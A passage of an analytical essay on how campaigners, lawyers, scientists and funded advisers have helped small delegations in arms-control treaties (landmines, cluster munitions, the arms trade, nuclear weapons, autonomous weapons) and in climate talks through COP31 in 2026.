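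The funding does not explain all of this. Island goods had entered Australia and New Zealand almost entirely duty-free since the 1980s, so the islands had little left to win on tariffs and not much to offer in exchange for jobs. A well-funded adviser would have faced the same difficulty. Fiji and Papua New Guinea turned the agreement down, so the arrangement did not stop governments from judging for themselves, though these two had the most officials of their own.

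Australia and New Zealand still pay for much of PACER Plus's operation. They had committed about US$42 million by late 2025 (RNZ, 2025) and have renewed support for its implementation office until 2030 (DFAT, *Independent Evaluation PACER Plus Implementation Package 2020-2025*).

The two governments have also offered to pay the fee for Pacific members of the WTO to join the Advisory Centre. Fiji's fee is CHF 43,000, and Fijian officials urged parliament to accept the offer before it closed on 30 June 2026. The two governments would again be paying for legal help that a country might one day use against them. But this is a single payment into the Centre's endowment, and neither government could withdraw it if Fiji sued.

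## Campaigners and humanitarian lawyers in arms treaties, 1996–2026

Delegates to arms talks usually cannot look up how often a bomb fails to explode, how many a country holds or how its generals plan to use them, whereas trade officials can look up another country's tariffs. Armies keep this information secret, and manufacturers publish the figures that favour their products. The states that own the weapons also employ engineers and officers who can interpret the data, while a small state may send one diplomat who covers several other subjects.

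Outsiders could supply some of the expertise that under-resourced delegations lacked because weapons leave evidence where they land. Surgeons and mine clearers had information about mines and cluster bombs that the weapons' owners had little reason to collect.

### Red Cross surgeons and the landmine ban, 1997

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss-based humanitarian organisation, ran hospitals near several heavily mined countries. In 1991 one of its surgeons, Robin Coupland, and a colleague published an analysis of 757 patients injured by mines, grouped by pattern of wound. People who stepped on a buried mine typically lost a foot or a leg. Delegates could read these findings without needing any army to release information.

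In 1996 the ICRC also challenged the military case for mines. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined 26 conflicts for the organisation and concluded that mines had rarely affected the outcome of a war. Officers from several countries endorsed his findings, which foreign ministers without their own specialists could cite when their defence ministries objected.

In May 1996, governments ended a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, with new limits on mines but no ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two members of the ICRC's delegation, describes "widespread dismay" at the outcome. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW and sign it by December 1997. Austria drafted the text.

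Governments sponsored some of the meetings that followed and NGOs sponsored others, according to Human Rights Watch (2011), one of the groups involved. A few meetings developed the wording, and many more built political support. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the NGO coalition behind much of this work, had no secretariat or central office, according to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website. Three of the campaign's leaders worked on responses to the draft during the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997.

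Norway, the host, let the campaign attend as an observer with the right to speak. Canada and a few other governments put campaigners in their delegations, but most of these governments had plenty of staff. Poorer delegations got help mainly from outside, through briefings and written comments on the drafts.

Comments from the ICRC and the campaign helped change two definitions in the Oslo text. The 1996 CCW rules covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC and the campaign objected that an army could keep a mine by saying it had some other main purpose, and the Oslo text left out "primarily". The draft also exempted anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tries to remove the mine. Campaigners called this a loophole because some of these mines could also kill a person who touched one by accident. Negotiators kept the exemption but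 narrowed the definition of the device to one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Campaigners therefore read the treaty as banning anti-vehicle mines that an accidental touch can set off, but several governments have never accepted that reading.

The United States wanted larger changes. It asked for an exception for Korea and a definition that would exempt some of its anti-tank weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, and for a right to withdraw if attacked, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that reported from Oslo. It later replaced the Korean exception with a nine-year delay of some provisions, and left the talks when that failed too. A two-thirds majority could adopt the text under the conference's rules, so no single state could block it. Peace Magazine credited small states and middle powers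 with holding out "despite tremendous pressure to do otherwise".

The two definitions are the best evidence that advisers changed the treaty. The advisers are harder to credit with the ban itself, because Canada's deadline and Princess Diana's visit to a minefield in Angola also helped support grow from about fifty governments in October 1996 to 122 signatories in December 1997.

### Counting failed bomblets, 2007–2008

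Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Governments that wanted to keep some cluster munitions argued that newer models were reliable enough to be safe, and several proposed exempting from a ban those with a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as 1%.

The M85 was an Israeli-designed bomblet with a mechanism meant to destroy it if it failed to explode on impact. Its makers advertised a failure rate below 1%, and government trials had produced figures of roughly 1–2%. Israel's use of M85s in southern Lebanon in 2006 let outsiders check these figures. Colin King, a British bomb-disposal specialist, worked with Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, and a scientist from Norway's defence research establishment. They compared the number of unexploded M85s they found at strike sites with the number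 the shells had carried, and estimated that about 10% had failed.

One common type of shell carries 49 of these bomblets, so an army that fires 1,000 shells scatters 49,000. A 1% failure rate leaves 490 unexploded for farmers and children to find, and a 10% rate leaves 4,900. Trials tend to use flat, hard ranges, whereas in war bomblets also fall on soft soil and into trees. The study required no secret data, but the investigators needed people who could recognise the weapon and knew how its fuse worked. A defence ministry that sympathised with the campaign supplied some of that expertise.

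The group published its study in late 2007, about six months before governments met in Dublin to finish the treaty. Britain, which owned M85 shells and had wanted to keep them, gave up its cluster munitions during the conference. The treaty that 107 states adopted contains no failure-rate exemption. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if the weapon has fewer than ten bomblets and each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. The M85, which weighs about 300 grams and cannot detect targets, fails several of these tests.

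Of the four treaties, this is the clearest case of a measurement affecting the text, because the study challenged the number on which the exemption relied. States that owned such weapons still influenced the treaty. The exclusion fits the guided anti-tank shells that Germany, France and Sweden held, which carry two large submunitions each. American allies also obtained an article that lets members fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions.

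### Lawyers for the arms trade treaty, 2012–2013

The Arms Trade Treaty obliges governments to assess each arms export and refuse some of them, rather than banning any weapon, so small differences in legal wording were central to the negotiation. Lawyers, some working with the campaign coalition Control Arms and others volunteering their time, helped delegations without specialists work out what each new draft would oblige them to do. The EU, whose members include several large arms exporters, also paid for expertise by financing regional seminars before the talks.

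Women's organisations wanted the Arms Trade Treaty to cover gender-based violence. The July 2012 draft only required an exporting government to "consider taking feasible measures" to keep arms from being used for such violence. Campaigners circulated stronger wording, which Iceland and other governments promoted with the support of around a hundred states. Under the final Article 7, the exporter "shall take into account" the risk. This made the obligation part of the risk assessment, although it still does not specify how large a risk is too large.

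The campaign wanted governments to refuse exports where there was a "substantial" risk of serious harm, but the Arms Trade Treaty requires refusal only if the risk is "overriding". An exporter can therefore argue that the benefits to peace and security outweigh a serious danger. African, Caribbean and Pacific states wanted full controls on ammunition but got a separate article that applies the export rules to it and omits some others, such as those on imports and brokering.

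Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, and the UN General Assembly then adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Large exporters took part in the talks throughout and shaped the wording. The weaker threshold suggests how much the states that wanted a strict treaty had to concede to them.

Delegations still save reading time by using summaries from Control Arms. Its *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026), published before the members' conference in August 2026, sets the campaign's own comments beside summaries of the official papers. One comment urged more states from Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Middle East to name the issues they want a new strategy to address. A delegate who has time to read only the summary gets the campaign's opinion along with the facts, though in this case the campaign was encouraging states to raise their own priorities.

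### Physicists and campaign lawyers in the nuclear ban, 2017

Delegates who negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could not inspect warheads, and no nuclear-armed state attended the talks. They relied on the International Committee of the Red Cross's assessment that no organisation could give adequate help after a nuclear strike, on lawyers from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and its partners, and on physicists, including a group at Princeton University.

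Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, and her students pressed for the nuclear ban treaty to include duties towards people harmed by nuclear explosions, much like those in the cluster munitions treaty. An early draft gave states with contaminated land only a right to request help cleaning it up. The final text requires them to take "necessary and appropriate measures" and requires other members to assist them if able. This is good evidence that the lawyers changed the text, but it is less clear that the change suited every affected state. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, has not joined, and its officials have worried that the treaty puts too much responsibility on the victims' own governments. The United States has not joined either, so it has no obligations under the treaty.

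Verification caused the longest technical argument. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to keep any inspection agreements they already have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Those with no agreement must accept at least the standard one, which lets the agency check a country's nuclear material. Critics, including officials in Sweden and Switzerland, wanted the treaty to require the agency's stronger "additional protocol", which gives inspectors wider access to search for undeclared work. Supporters answered that several developing countries saw the protocol as voluntary and that the treaty lowered nobody's existing obligations. Both of the supporters' claims are correct, but a state without the protocol can join the treaty and never accept it.

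Nuclear-armed states can join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in two ways. They can disarm first and then let inspectors confirm it, or join and then destroy their weapons under an agreed plan. The treaty assigns inspection to a "competent international authority" that members would choose later. Negotiators would have found it hard to write detailed procedures without the nuclear-armed states, because inspectors have to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

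Princeton physicists had worked on this problem. In a method that Alexander Glaser and two colleagues published in 2014, the warhead's owner preloads a set of detectors with the opposite of the pattern that a genuine warhead produces when neutrons pass through it. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading, and the inspector learns nothing else. A fake produces a visibly uneven reading. Methods like this made it reasonable to leave the verification details until later, but no state has used one to dismantle a warhead under the treaty.

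### Treaties without the weapons' owners

Critics object that the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear bans moved quickly because the states with most to lose stayed away. Russia, an observer at the Oslo landmine conference, warned that the treaty "cannot be considered as universal", according to The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*. On this view, advisers to small delegations won arguments that their main opponents were not there to contest. The arms trade treaty supports the critics, since exporters took part in the negotiations and the threshold was weaker.

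Supporters reply that a ban changes what other states consider acceptable. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it used the banned mines only once afterwards, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). But the American pause on exports began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the same shift in opinion may have produced both. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm, still listed 12 non-members that develop, produce or acquire the mines, including China, India and Russia.

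Events since then have weakened the reply. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use of landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty the same month, and Finland followed in January 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) dates the last of the five exits, Poland's, to 20 February. All five countries border Russia, which has used mines widely in Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

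Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. The other members answered that the treaty does not allow suspension. It also bars a country from completing a withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine remains legally bound, but Landmine Monitor has found that it used mines, as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports. The 1997 negotiators had refused an American demand to allow withdrawal in wartime, but Ukraine's decision shows that this rule can do little to restrain a government fighting an invasion.

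The exits support the critics on one point, that a state can easily give up a weapon it doesn't expect to need. Finland and Poland, which had more reason than most to think they might need it, did not become full members until 2012. But the five states that left had their own soldiers and defence analysts to advise them when they joined. No African, Caribbean or Pacific member has left, and the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined as the others were leaving, so 162 states remain bound. If campaigners had pushed small states into a policy they did not want, some might have used the European exits as an excuse to leave too.

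### Autonomous weapons: the 2026 talks

Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, have stayed inside the CCW, where the states that own such weapons take part and any member can block a decision. An expert group has met for ten days a year. Its mandate, quoted in United Nations (2025), calls for legal, military and technological expertise and the widest possible participation, and refers to the CCW's sponsorship programme. Donor governments fund this programme so that delegates from poorer countries can travel to Geneva. Much of the drafting takes place in informal consultations between and alongside the formal sessions.

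Evidence of the kind that helped with mines and bomblets is scarce for autonomous weapons. Wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target, and the developers hold the test results. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). A small delegation could quote Amodei but had no means of checking his claim or a developer's tests of an AI model.

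Definitions are easier to borrow, and several organisations offer them. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". UN guidance refers to weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets. The extra verb could matter, because if a weapon must do all three to count, one whose operator has already identified the target falls outside the rules. The wording did not start with humanitarian lawyers. A 2012 US defence department directive already described weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so nobody can trace the group's definition to a single adviser.

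The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it repeatedly. On 28 January 2026 he consulted observers in an online meeting for international organisations, campaign groups and states outside the convention, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But during the March session, two evening consultations took place without civil society. A delegation that relied on a campaigner's advice during meetings would have had to name her as a delegate or attend without her.

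At that session the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations objected was too weak. During the week, the number of states that supported starting negotiations based on the chair's text grew from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined them. Campaigners had lobbied for this, but African governments had also discussed the subject at regional conferences, and a joint statement does not show who first suggested it. Before the last session, in August, campaigners briefed delegates on the timetable and the case for negotiating, as in the paper by Stop Killer Robots (2026).

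The ICRC gave delegates clauses they could propose as their own. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked them to protect the draft's definition and its detailed measures on human control, warned that two safeguards were missing, and supplied a sentence for each. The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is close to the wording of the 1997 landmine treaty. The second would limit these weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. That limit was in the chair's December 2025 text but not in the July 2026 draft report. To show why it matters, the paper gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and is back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes, an argument that a delegation without a military lawyer could follow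 before reading out the clause.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch credited the ICRC, civil society and academics with contributing important expertise, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control the weapons.

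At the review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Under the consensus rule, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the proposal. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News'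 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The states that want a binding treaty could start separate negotiations, as Canada did in 1996. The resulting treaty would probably include both of the ICRC's clauses, but the countries building the weapons would probably not sign it.

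## Permanent support for small delegations in climate talks, 2009–2026

A climate agreement needs the largest emitters, whereas the landmine and cluster munition bans could go ahead without the states that had most to lose. The largest emitters tend to settle the final wording late and in small meetings. On the last day of the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the leaders of fewer than 30 governments wrote the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text, while most delegations waited outside.

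Grenada, which chaired the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), and the Maldives were both in that room. The president of the Maldives had brought a British writer, Mark Lynas, as his climate adviser. Lynas described the meeting in The Guardian a few days later and blamed China for removing the emissions targets. Tuvalu was not in the room. Its lead negotiator, an Australian academic named Ian Fry, rejected the Accord in the closing plenary and compared its offer of money to thirty pieces of silver. Several Latin American governments and Sudan also objected, so the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it.

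The small islands' alliance was split at Copenhagen, because Grenada and the Maldives wanted the conference to adopt the Accord. The Accord included a promise to consider a 1.5°C limit by 2015, which islands in the room had fought for. Michael, Fiji's chief negotiator, instead remembers Copenhagen as the time small islands refused a deal made outside the process and were proved right.

A small delegation needed quick answers that night. It had to know what "taking note" would commit it to, who else might hold out and for what, and how much warming the current emissions offers would allow, which a leaked note by the UN secretariat put at about 3°C. An expert who had flown in for a workshop could not supply this, and over the next few years several organisations turned occasional help into permanent services.

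### A negotiating day, with help

Charlene Hoff of the Cook Islands foreign ministry coordinated the alliance's position on cutting emissions at COP31 in November 2026. According to *Pacific voices fighting to keep 1.5°C alive* (Tikotikoivatu-Sefeti, 2026), Hoff was reading WhatsApp messages and emails by six in the morning to find out what had happened overnight. The alliance then met to compare notes and agree on the day's priorities. When a new draft came out, delegates went through the wording, looked for gaps and prepared what they would say.

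The alliance's hired advisers do much of the work behind that morning meeting. During the talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement, they wrote morning and evening updates, checked whether agreed phrases had disappeared from each draft, and turned expert findings into talking points, according to UNDP's *Rising Tides, Rising Capacity* (2017). They also recorded which trade-offs the members had accepted. When a government sent a different person to each session, the new delegate could read what the last one had agreed to.

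Legal Response International, a London charity that British lawyers set up in 2009, gives free advice to poor and climate-vulnerable countries. A delegate who notices that "shall" has become "should" in one paragraph can ask the charity about it. Its liaison officers attend the UN sessions and pass questions on to volunteer lawyers, who explain the wording, set out the options or draft a statement. Master's students help with research. The service is confidential and, like the trade law centre in Geneva, does not recommend policies.

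Questions about temperature go to Climate Analytics, a research institute founded in Berlin in 2008 and led by Bill Hare, an Australian physicist who used to work for Greenpeace. With money from the German environment ministry, it has supplied science to both the alliance and the LDCs. A full climate model takes weeks to run on a supercomputer, so the institute's analysts use a much simpler one that can run hundreds of variations of an emissions path during a session. Delegates can make a rough estimate themselves using the IPCC's figure of about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A weaker clause that lets the world emit an extra 200 billion tonnes, about five years' worth at today's rate, would add roughly 0.09°C.

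Independent Diplomat, a non-profit founded in 2004 by the former British diplomat Carne Ross, gave tactical advice, sometimes for a fee and sometimes for free. It worked for the Marshall Islands in the years before the 2015 Paris conference, and one of its staff, the Australian lawyer Dean Bialek, sat on the country's delegation. Such an adviser spends the day finding out what other ministers will accept and deciding whom his own minister should see next.

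Oxford's training body, ecbi, does most of its work between conferences. Since 2005 it has brought experienced negotiators from developing countries to Oxford for a week of discussion, partly with European counterparts. Yale, Vermont Law School and others have also placed students with small delegations, where they took notes in meetings that nobody else on the delegation could attend. This helps a small team, but the students leave at the end of term.

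### The island fellows

The alliance had tried short courses. UNDP's *Capacity Building of SIDS Climate Change Negotiators* (2014) evaluated an Australian-funded project to train island negotiators, which included a workshop in New York. In 2014 the alliance's chair set up a longer programme to build lasting capacity in member governments, according to AOSIS (2022). It brings young officials to New York as fellows for about a year. They take a semester-long course at Columbia University, work from their country's UN mission and join the alliance's team at the climate talks. The terms in AOSIS (2018) require fellows to spend four days a week on the alliance's work, which leaves one day a week for the sponsoring mission until they graduate.

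Nellie Catzim, a conservationist from Belize, was a fellow at the Paris conference. The alliance's finance team was short of people, so it sent her to a breakout session, where she expected to take notes. The chair instead asked her to settle a disagreement with the United States. She and the Americans agreed on wording to simplify small islands' access to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. The Paris Agreement contains a clause on simplified approval procedures that singles out the LDCs and small island states.

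Isis Gonsalves, a government lawyer from St Vincent and the Grenadines, suggested in 2016 that the alliance ask for figures on what each developed country gives, because only the total was public. The alliance adopted the idea and other states debated it, but it did not reach the final text.

The fellowship was part of a support programme that UNDP, the UN's development agency, managed for the alliance from 2013 to 2017. The programme cost $4.794 million, or about $960,000 a year, which is less than $25,000 a year for each member state. The European Commission paid most of it, and Australia, Sweden, Norway and Finland contributed. UNDP credits the programme with stronger joint positions, better links to other developing countries and several gains in the Paris text. It also credits the programme with the "action agenda", a set of voluntary projects by companies, cities and governments that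 the alliance began to promote in 2013.

UNDP made these claims about its own programme, with help from the alliance's staff. The action agenda also had powerful sponsors, including France, Peru and the UN secretary-general. The account of daily work is more persuasive than the list of results because it describes tasks that somebody clearly had to do. Janine Felson, a Belizean diplomat, said in the same publication that the advisers gave the alliance an institutional memory that lasted from one chair to the next. The alliance needed this because a new government takes the chair every few years.

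### How 1.5°C got into the Paris Agreement

Islands were campaigning to limit warming to 1.5°C by about 2008, when the EU and most other governments talked about 2°C. Most of the help came after that campaign began, and the Commission-funded programme started four years later.

Scientists had studied a 1.5°C limit much less than a 2°C one, and its opponents could point this out. In June 2010 the alliance asked the UN secretariat for a technical paper comparing the two limits, but Saudi Arabia and a few other oil exporters blocked the request. That December the Cancún conference adopted 2°C as the goal but agreed to review between 2013 and 2015 whether to lower it to 1.5°C.

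The review gave the islands what the blocked paper would have given them. Governments questioned more than 70 experts over two years, and in May 2015 the official report concluded that 2°C was not a safe level for everyone and that countries should keep warming as far below that as they could. It also stated that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

Climate Analytics worked on that weakness. Weeks before the Paris conference, its researcher Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues circulated a study comparing the effects of the two limits, which gave island ministers figures for the benefits of the lower one. At 2°C, virtually all tropical coral reefs would be at risk of severe degradation. At 1.5°C, the share would fall to about 70% by 2100, and the sea would rise about 10 centimetres less over the century than the roughly half a metre expected at 2°C.

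Ministers then had to find allies. Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, began gathering a small group of counterparts from rich and poor countries in July 2015. The group went public during the Paris conference as the High Ambition Coalition, with the EU and dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The United States and Brazil then joined. Bialek helped to run the coalition, as did Farhana Yamin, a British lawyer who had worked for FIELD, the charity that advised the islands in the 1990s. The final text commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue "efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

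The islands proposed the 1.5°C limit and kept repeating it for seven years. Advisers made it defensible and kept 39 governments on the same wording. They probably also made de Brum's coalition easier to assemble, but they could not have made it attractive. Other foreign ministers came to his meetings because he represented a country that might disappear and had seen an American nuclear test as a child. The French hosts wanted a success, and the Americans wanted an agreement that China and India would also sign.

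The concession also required little of large emitters. A goal to "pursue efforts" does not oblige any country to make a particular cut, and the pledges offered in Paris pointed to about 2.7°C of warming. Isabel Monteiro, a former fellow from Cabo Verde, told UNDP that without the alliance there would have been no 1.5°C goal. That seems right about the text of the agreement, but by late 2026 the UN's environment programme had concluded that the world will exceed 1.5°C.

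### Foreign advisers and foreign money

Australian newspapers criticised Fry during the Copenhagen talks, pointing out that he had wept for Tuvalu in the plenary but lived near Canberra, far from the sea. The objection is fair in general, since a foreigner does not have to live with what he concedes or refuses, but it fits Fry badly. He had worked for Tuvalu's government for about a decade, its prime minister defended the same position in Copenhagen, and Tuvalu kept him on for another ten years. Nobody has produced evidence that Tuvaluans wanted the Accord. Lynas is a more awkward case, because he used access the Maldives had given him to publish an attack on China, with which the Maldives still had to negotiate.

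A second complaint is that advisers do the work and local people never learn to do it. The alliance responded with the fellowship. By 2016 it had trained a dozen people, and SPREP counted 12 past and present fellows at that year's conference in Marrakech. Of the six UNDP profiled, four were working at their countries' missions in New York, one was in Tuvalu's foreign ministry, and Catzim was advising an NGO, the Caribbean Community and Belize's delegation. One of the four, Ismail Zahir of the Maldives, had also joined the alliance's support team.

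So the training did produce negotiators, mostly for New York. Officials at home have to carry out what those negotiators agree to, and a ministry that sends its only climate specialist abroad for a year may not get her back. Rennier Gadabu of Nauru helped to write his country's emissions plan and also served at its mission. UNDP presumably picked graduates who had done well, and six people are too few to show what usually happened. Felson, a different kind of example, was still speaking for the alliance at the UN in June 2026, nine years after praising its advisers (AOSIS, 2026). She spoke for 37 of its 39 members, presumably because the Cook Islands and Niue do not belong to the UN.

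Funding comes project by project. When the programme managed by UNDP was ending, Italy agreed to keep the fellowship going through 2018. The Italian Ministry of the Environment, Land and Sea lists €931,420 for that year and four people trained, or about €233,000 each if the grant paid for nothing else. The Netherlands had also contributed. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which channels donors' money to environmental projects, has approved the concept for a $3.5 million grant to strengthen the alliance's secretariat, partly by helping it meet donors' standards for managing money. Each new donor requires another proposal and set of reports, and a good adviser whose contract is ending may leave before the next grant arrives.

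The charge that donors shaped the alliance's priorities is harder to test. The European Commission was both the largest funder of the alliance's advisers and its main partner on 1.5°C. If funding had determined the islands' positions, they should have pushed hardest where Europe agreed with them and less elsewhere. But they also pressed for years on loss and damage, despite resistance from the EU and other rich countries. Zahir recalled that some countries had treated the issue as a red line, and that the alliance kept pushing until the Paris Agreement included a separate article on it.

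Catzim's research as a fellow supports the same conclusion. She studied a proposed levy on shipping and aviation, which had support in Europe as a way to raise climate finance. She found that it would sharply raise the cost of living on remote islands, and reported this to the alliance's negotiators. Funders could still have influenced which topics went unstudied. European money funded a great deal of work on temperature and climate finance, and an island government free to choose might have spent some of it on fisheries or debt.

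### The Coalition for Rainforest Nations

The Coalition for Rainforest Nations shows how hard it can be to distinguish a coalition's secretariat from an adviser with a cause. Kevin Conrad, the son of American missionaries, grew up in Papua New Guinea and studied business in New York. With Prime Minister Michael Somare's backing, he became the country's climate envoy and also ran the coalition from New York.

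In 2005 Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed that developing countries should earn money for reducing deforestation, which the Kyoto rules did not reward. The idea became REDD+, a system under which a country estimates how much forest carbon it would otherwise have lost, measures what it actually lost, and seeks payment for the difference. Article 5 of the Paris Agreement refers to it. Kevin Conrad, Papua New Guinea's negotiator, became briefly famous at the 2007 Bali conference when he told the United States to lead or else "get out of the way". The American delegation dropped its objection to the text minutes later, though many other countries had also been pressing it to do so.

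Critics see the coalition as a private organisation that found governments to carry its proposal. They point out that payment depends on a guess about how much forest a country would have lost, so a country that exaggerates the loss can earn credits without protecting any extra trees. The coalition has also promoted a marketplace where governments sell these carbon credits, so it has an interest in lenient rules. Some governments and other experts on forests and carbon markets have wanted stricter outside checks.

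Its defenders answer that more than 50 countries have taken part and that governments can leave. Costa Rica had been paying landowners to keep forests since the 1990s, so it did not need an outsider to suggest the idea. Countries with forests and little industry also had reason to want the money. The idea itself therefore looks like a shared interest. The detailed rules are more doubtful, because a forest ministry with few carbon specialists would struggle to tell whether a generous baseline served the country or the people selling its credits.

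### Cheap to fund, easy to cut

The services have always depended on a few governments, and several of them are now cutting aid. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025 and has left the Paris Agreement for a second time, and Britain, Germany and France have reduced their aid budgets. Michael estimates the fall in developed countries' new pledges of public climate finance in 2026 at around 70%.

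Those pledges mostly pay for projects such as sea walls and solar plants, so the figure does not measure changes in funding for advice. Developed countries provided around $30 billion in public money for adaptation in 2024, and the programme that served the whole alliance had cost about one dollar for every $31,000 of that. A donor could easily afford to keep it going, but a programme that produces no buildings is also easy to drop. The clearest shortfall so far is in travel money, as at COP30 in Belém.

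Regional bodies have taken on some of the work of supporting small delegations. At COP31, Karlos Lee Moresi of the Pacific Islands Forum's secretariat advised Pacific negotiators on climate finance under a joint scheme run by SPREP. Tikotikoivatu-Sefeti describes him waiting for the presidency's text like everyone else. A regional post lasts longer than a consultancy, though the Forum also relies heavily on Australia and New Zealand.

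### Antalya, November 2026

Turkey hosted COP31 and Australia ran the negotiations on behalf of a Pacific bid, which gave the islands unusual access. On 6 October, at a preparatory meeting in Fiji and Tuvalu, Pacific leaders issued the Taku Pakasoa Declaration, in which they called for deep cuts to limit the overshoot of 1.5°C and reaffirmed COP28's 2023 decision that countries should transition away from fossil fuels.

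The presidency's proposed cover decision, the "Antalya Pact", did not mention fossil fuels. According to Michael, its only specific number for the energy system was an aspiration to capture carbon dioxide at "gigatonne scale" by 2035. One gigatonne a year is about a fortieth of current global emissions. The islands also objected to counting the use of captured carbon, which in their view meant pumping it into oil wells to extract more oil.

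The pact repeated an earlier promise to triple adaptation finance but gave no baseline, which left tens of billions of dollars a year in doubt. Tripling the $30 billion of 2024 gives $90 billion a year, while the $120 billion target that Carbon Brief reports was under discussion implies a baseline of $40 billion. The UN estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. A finance adviser can quickly calculate how much the baseline changes the target, so that a minister can use the figure in the next meeting.

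Advisers could do much less about the process. They had no new texts to analyse between Thursday 19 November and the early hours of Sunday the 22nd. Consultations began at ten minutes' notice, and Michael's team went almost two days without sleep. He also describes countries that backed Pacific priorities in closed rooms and argued against them in larger ones. Knowing this may help a negotiator next time, but a briefing paper would not have made those countries repeat their support in the larger rooms.

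A secretariat also could not supply a common position where the members did not have one. Michael writes that small island states rejected the pact from the outset. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) of Third World Network, an NGO that usually sides with the larger developing countries, give a different account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They report that some members of the alliance joined the EU in telling the presidency they would reject any outcome without a roadmap away from fossil fuels. Other members separately told the presidency that the decision must leave out anything voluntary or disputed, which meant leaving out the roadmap.

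Chatterjee and Kung's account relies on unnamed sources and blames the EU throughout. But the two sides' numbers cannot both be right, because the convention has fewer than 200 members. Supporters of the fossil fuel language claimed more than 130 countries, and Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 against the roadmap. Some governments were probably counted with their bloc regardless of their own views, or supported the general commitment but not the roadmap.

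The alliance said publicly that the text did not guarantee its members' survival, according to EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026). A year earlier it had accepted a deal in Belém that did not name fossil fuels either, and called it "imperfect, but necessary for progress" in AOSIS's *COP30 Concludes with Essential Progress to Limit Climate Action* (2025). The carbon capture target may explain part of the change, as may Fiji's drought, which led the government to declare a national disaster on 18 November while its negotiators were in Antalya.

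The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, and the conference did not adopt it. The EU alone could have stopped it, so the islands' objection did not decide the outcome. The October declaration had already committed Pacific leaders to the position that Fiji defended, which counts against the critics' suggestion that the islands were following a funder. Fiji also joined the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Panama in the last huddle over the text, which no adviser could have entered without a state's badge.

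Michael argues that a weak decision would have set the upper limit for what COP32 in Addis Ababa could agree, and that without one the COP28 commitment remains the minimum. Legally, the commitment would have stood either way, because a later text does not repeal what it leaves out. His argument is stronger as a point about bargaining, because negotiators do tend to start from the latest agreed wording. But having no decision meant a year without a political signal or even the vague promise on adaptation money.

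Governments adopted 46 of the nearly 60 other decisions. Under the convention's draft rules, unfinished items pass automatically to the next conference. One of them is the work programme on cutting emissions, the subject Hoff coordinates for the alliance.

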